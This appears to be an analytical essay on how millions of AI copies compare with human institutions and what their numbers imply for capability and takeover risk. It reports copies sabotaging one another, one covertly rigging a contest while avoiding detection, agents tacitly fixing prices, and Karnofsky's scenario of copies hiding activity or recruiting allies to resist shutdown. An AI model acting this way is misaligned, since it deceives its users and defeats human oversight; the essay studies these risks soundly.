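Copies of an AI model have some of the weaknesses that limit human institutions, but not others. The table lists eight of these weaknesses, with a judgment on whether the copies share each one.

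| Lesson from human institutions | Does it apply to AI copies? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and training people is slow | Mostly not | A developer can start another trained copy at once, but unwritten knowledge still takes time to learn |
| Messages lose information | Yes for most current agents; open for later ones | Most groups fail to pool facts that each member holds alone |
| Members have conflicting interests | Open | Copies have no careers, but they fight when their instructions conflict |
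| People leave and forget | Partly | Copies don't resign, but each one loses its working context unless something saves it |
| Shared errors limit joint judgement | Yes, more strongly | Copies of a model make very similar mistakes |
| Someone has to check the work | Yes | The largest successes had a fast automatic check |
| Institutions decay | Open | Owners can save a working version, but no AI organization has existed for long |
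| Work depends on outside resources | Yes | Experiments, customers and regulators keep their own pace |

### Recruitment, memory and decay

Patel makes the strongest claims that AI could escape human limits, though he gives his account only a 25% chance of being roughly right. In his account, a firm with one outstanding engineer could run thousands of copies of that engineer. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project. Since the firm would spread the cost of training over all the copies, it could afford to train them in far more subjects than any person has time to learn.

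In a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel added that a copy can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Brooks's programmers lost a month teaching each group of newcomers. Hiring is also less risky because each new worker is a copy of a model the employer has already tested, though every copy will share any flaw the tests miss.

Reading the files works only for knowledge that someone has written down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of what organizations know is not in their records. AI systems would have to learn it by doing the work, and for complex tasks they might have to do so separately in each organization. The Indian weaving plants, for example, had no standard method for acting on defects in their cloth, so a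 copy that had read every file would still have had to develop one.

Once one copy has learned something, the others may acquire it with little extra work. Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). Teams already use written summaries. The agents who formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, kept a shared record. Merging what thousands of copies have learned into one model without loss is still speculative.

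Copies of a model don't retire or join a competitor. But an instance's context disappears when its run ends, unless the instance left notes or someone saved its state. A company that switches to a new model also replaces all its copies of the old one on the same day. The new copies may be more capable, but they will have only the records of the old copies' work.

It is harder to judge whether an AI firm would decay the way human institutions do. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, who can't be copied, so a corporation may not even manage to reproduce itself from one decade to the next. An AI firm could save a working version of itself and restart it later.

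Restoring an earlier version would help only if someone noticed the decline and knew which version to choose. After the Challenger accident, NASA knew what it had to change, made the changes and then undid them. An old version may also no longer suit the firm's customers or comply with the law.

AI copies lack some of the human traits that make institutions decay, such as the desire for promotion, but they share others. An agent that compares each new fault with the last one in the log, instead of with the original design, could come to accept danger as NASA's engineers did. The agents in the textbook project also became bureaucratic.

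### Communication and conflicting interests

Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" in automated firms, because copies of an AI could exchange the numbers inside their networks instead of words. In a footnote, he considers that words may be useful because they force a sender to compress information into an insight. Agents in the experiments so far communicated mostly in text, so their failures to pool facts don't show which view is right.

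Even perfect messages take time to read. Suppose each of a million copies sends its leader a 100-word report every day. A person reads about 250 words a minute. A leader that read 100 times as fast, without stopping, would get through 36 million words a day, so it would need almost three days to read one day's reports. The leader could run as several copies and divide the reports among them, but they would then have to summarize their shares for one another. The firm would again have layers of management, and each summary could leave out a fact the leader needed. *The UFAI among us* notes that corporations are already much better at passing information down a hierarchy than up it.

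Anthropic points out that people often spend a long time in meetings before starting a project because doing the work takes much longer than discussing it, whereas for an agent, explaining a task to another agent takes about as much work as doing it. This may change how AI teams should work, since two agents that do the same small job without consulting each other may waste less effort than two people would.

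Patel also thinks the agency problem would disappear inside an automated firm. If copies of Google's chief executive replaced its 30,000 middle managers, every manager would share the chief executive's goals.

Copies of the same model can have different goals, because goals also come from instructions. When Anthropic told copies of a model to rewrite one program in different programming languages, the copies sabotaged one another. In several trials, copies of Claude Mythos 5 settled the conflict with a contest to see whose version ran best. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

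A single owner could avoid such open contradictions, but most firms need some conflict. If one group of copies is told to increase sales and another is told to prevent accidents, they will disagree about when to launch a product, much as human departments do. The owner may want this disagreement, since a safety department that shares all the sales department's aims is of little use.

Patel accepts that the agency problem between the firm and its shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know nearly everything about the business while the owners would know roughly as little as they do now. He also expects automated firms to grow much larger, because firms tend to expand when coordinating work inside them becomes cheaper than buying it from others. But a very large firm can lose track of what its customers want, so he thinks it would still need profits and losses to show whether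 its plans were working.

### Shared errors and checking

People who disagree can catch one another's mistakes. Amodei doubts that AI systems would keep one another in check as reliably as rival people and states do, though some people hope they would. He argues that developers across the industry use similar methods to train and align their models, so the methods may fail everywhere at once. Because training is so expensive, most systems may also derive from a handful of models.

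The measured similarity of copies supports him, as does another Anthropic experiment. Agents played a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the others, but everyone does better if nobody betrays anyone. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

Human institutions have ways to handle unreliable members. Courts discount the testimony of people with something to gain, peer reviewers examine an author's claims, and people who lie risk their reputations. Anthropic observes that agents have no equivalents yet. An agent has no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember how it behaved. Engineers could build such systems for agents, and might make them stricter than the human ones, since software can log everything an agent does.

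Work is hardest to check when neither a proof checker nor an automatic test can be used. In the interview with Patel, Amodei was almost certain that AI would master tasks with checkable results, but had some doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR. He thinks that what models learn on checkable tasks already carries over to others. Such transfer would improve each copy's proposals, but a group of copies would still have to decide which proposal to follow.

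### Dependence on the outside world

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades because organizations change slowly. Their main precedent is electric power. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little productivity from electricity. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

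They add that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organizations, such as drug trials and changes in economic policy. Societies limit these experiments because they can do harm, and having more AI researchers would not change that.

Patel thinks people use slow adoption as an excuse for what the models can't yet do, since a firm should find it easier to take on AI copies than to hire people. Amodei disagrees, but he expects AI to spread faster than electricity did. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. Large companies still adopt its coding agent months later than startups do, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it first.

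The 2024 survey is too old to settle the argument, and Anthropic's revenue shows how much companies buy, not how much more they produce. A firm without human workers could skip the retraining that slowed electrification. But *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a forum post, lists steps that would remain between an invention and a sale, including prototypes, manufacturing, customer trials, regulatory approval and marketing. AI copies would speed up some of these steps much more than others. A new program might reach its users within a day, but a new drug would still have to complete its trials.

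### What a million copies are worth

Suppose a million copies each estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a tunnel, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of only 0.01. The formula for effective team size gives

1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.01) ≈ 100.

The average of the million copies' judgements is therefore about as accurate as the average of 100 independent ones. Its typical error is one tenth of a single copy's, whereas averaging a million independent judgements would reduce the error to one thousandth. The first thousand copies provide the equivalent of 91 independent judgements, and the other 999,000 add only about nine more.

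A correlation of 0.01 is probably too optimistic for copies of one model. On hard questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna found correlations above 0.5 between the copies they tested. At 0.5, a million copies would be worth two independent judgements.

Now suppose each copy has a different task and a 60% chance of completing it. The copies complete 600,000 tasks on average, and correlation between them affects only how far the total is likely to be from that average. If the copies succeeded or failed independently, the total would typically be off by about 500. But the copies share the same weaknesses, so their results are correlated, and a correlation of 0.01 would raise the typical difference to about 49,000.

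So the same million copies could be only as useful as 100 advisers on a single question and still do the work of a million employees. But for that, someone must find a million tasks worth doing and combine the results.

### Danger from instances that are each too weak

If a developer tests one instance of a model on a cyberattack and it fails, a million instances might still succeed, depending on why the first one failed.

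An instance may fail because the job is too long. If the attack takes 10,000 day-long pieces of work, one instance would need 27 years. A large enough group could do all the pieces in a day if no piece depended on another, but would then need time to fit them together. The agents on the Fermat project finished a very long job this way, with a published proof to guide them.

An instance may instead fail because a step requires an idea that no copy has, and a vote among a million copies would not produce that idea.

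Repeated attempts sometimes help. Suppose an instance succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts across many hard tasks. If success is pure luck and every task is equally hard, a million attempts at one task will almost certainly include a success. But the average would be the same if instances succeeded once in a thousand attempts on 1% of the tasks and could never do the other 99%. A million attempts at each task would then solve only 1% of them. In this second case, the correlation between copies' successes is only about 0.001, so when successes are rare, even a tiny correlation can remove most of the benefit of running many copies.

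Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known argument that numbers alone could be dangerous. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he assumes AI systems are no more capable than a skilled person who works remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one can run a huge number of copies on the same machines. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* gives the figures behind this as about 10^30 calculations to train the system and 10^14 per second to run a copy. One copy performs about 3 × 10^21 calculations in a year, so the computing used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year.

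The AI copies would number more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and over 5% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money and rent more computers. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world* describes a later version of the argument, in which tens or hundreds of billions of AI systems do most of the world's thinking. Karnofsky thinks that if people tried to switch the copies off, the copies could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or hide what they were doing on the servers they already had.

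The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took a thousandth as much computing and running each copy still took the same amount, the machines could run only about 300,000 copies. At 2021 prices, the assumed training would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so the argument relies on computing becoming much cheaper.

A more serious weakness is that Karnofsky assumes the copies work together, which is what large groups find hardest. He states this assumption openly and asks only whether AI systems that coordinated to overthrow humanity would succeed. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* asks what the manager of a trading firm would do with a million new employees, each of whom would need a job description and a place in a hierarchy. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to manage, but even a thousand office workers have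 to do things in the right order and avoid getting in one another's way.

The post offers some replies to its own objection. Scientific research may divide more easily than office work, companies would have years to develop ways of managing AI workers, and more powerful AI systems could supervise the rest. The post also describes a takeover as plausible without hundreds of millions of AI copies. If that is right, the total number of copies matters less than whether a much smaller group can organize itself.

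Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people go from not fighting to fighting as soon as they see a chance of winning together. Populations nearly always outnumber their governments, yet revolutions are rare, partly because nobody wants to start one alone. Copies of a model might coordinate more easily, since each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. Anthropic's selling agents matched one another's prices without exchanging messages. The similarity that reduces a million judgements to 100 could therefore help copies act at the same moment.

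A takeover would also require long projects in which copies combine different information, and most models Anthropic tested were bad at that. The strongest was much better, so this weakness may not last.

Some limits that slow ordinary uses of AI would give little protection against a hostile group. Amodei expects a well-aligned AI to obey the law even where the law is inefficient, but a hostile one would have no such reason to comply. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe applies to organizations that choose whether to use AI, and an attacker does not need the victim's approval. Physical limits would still apply, so a hostile group would probably find it easier to break into computers than to build weapons.

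A developer can learn something about what a million instances could do together without running them all. If a thousand attempts at a dangerous task all stop at the same step, more copies will probably stop there too, unless they can split that step into easier ones. If the attempts stop at many different steps, a group that shares its partial results might finish the task, so the failure of each instance on its own would be weak evidence that the group would fail.
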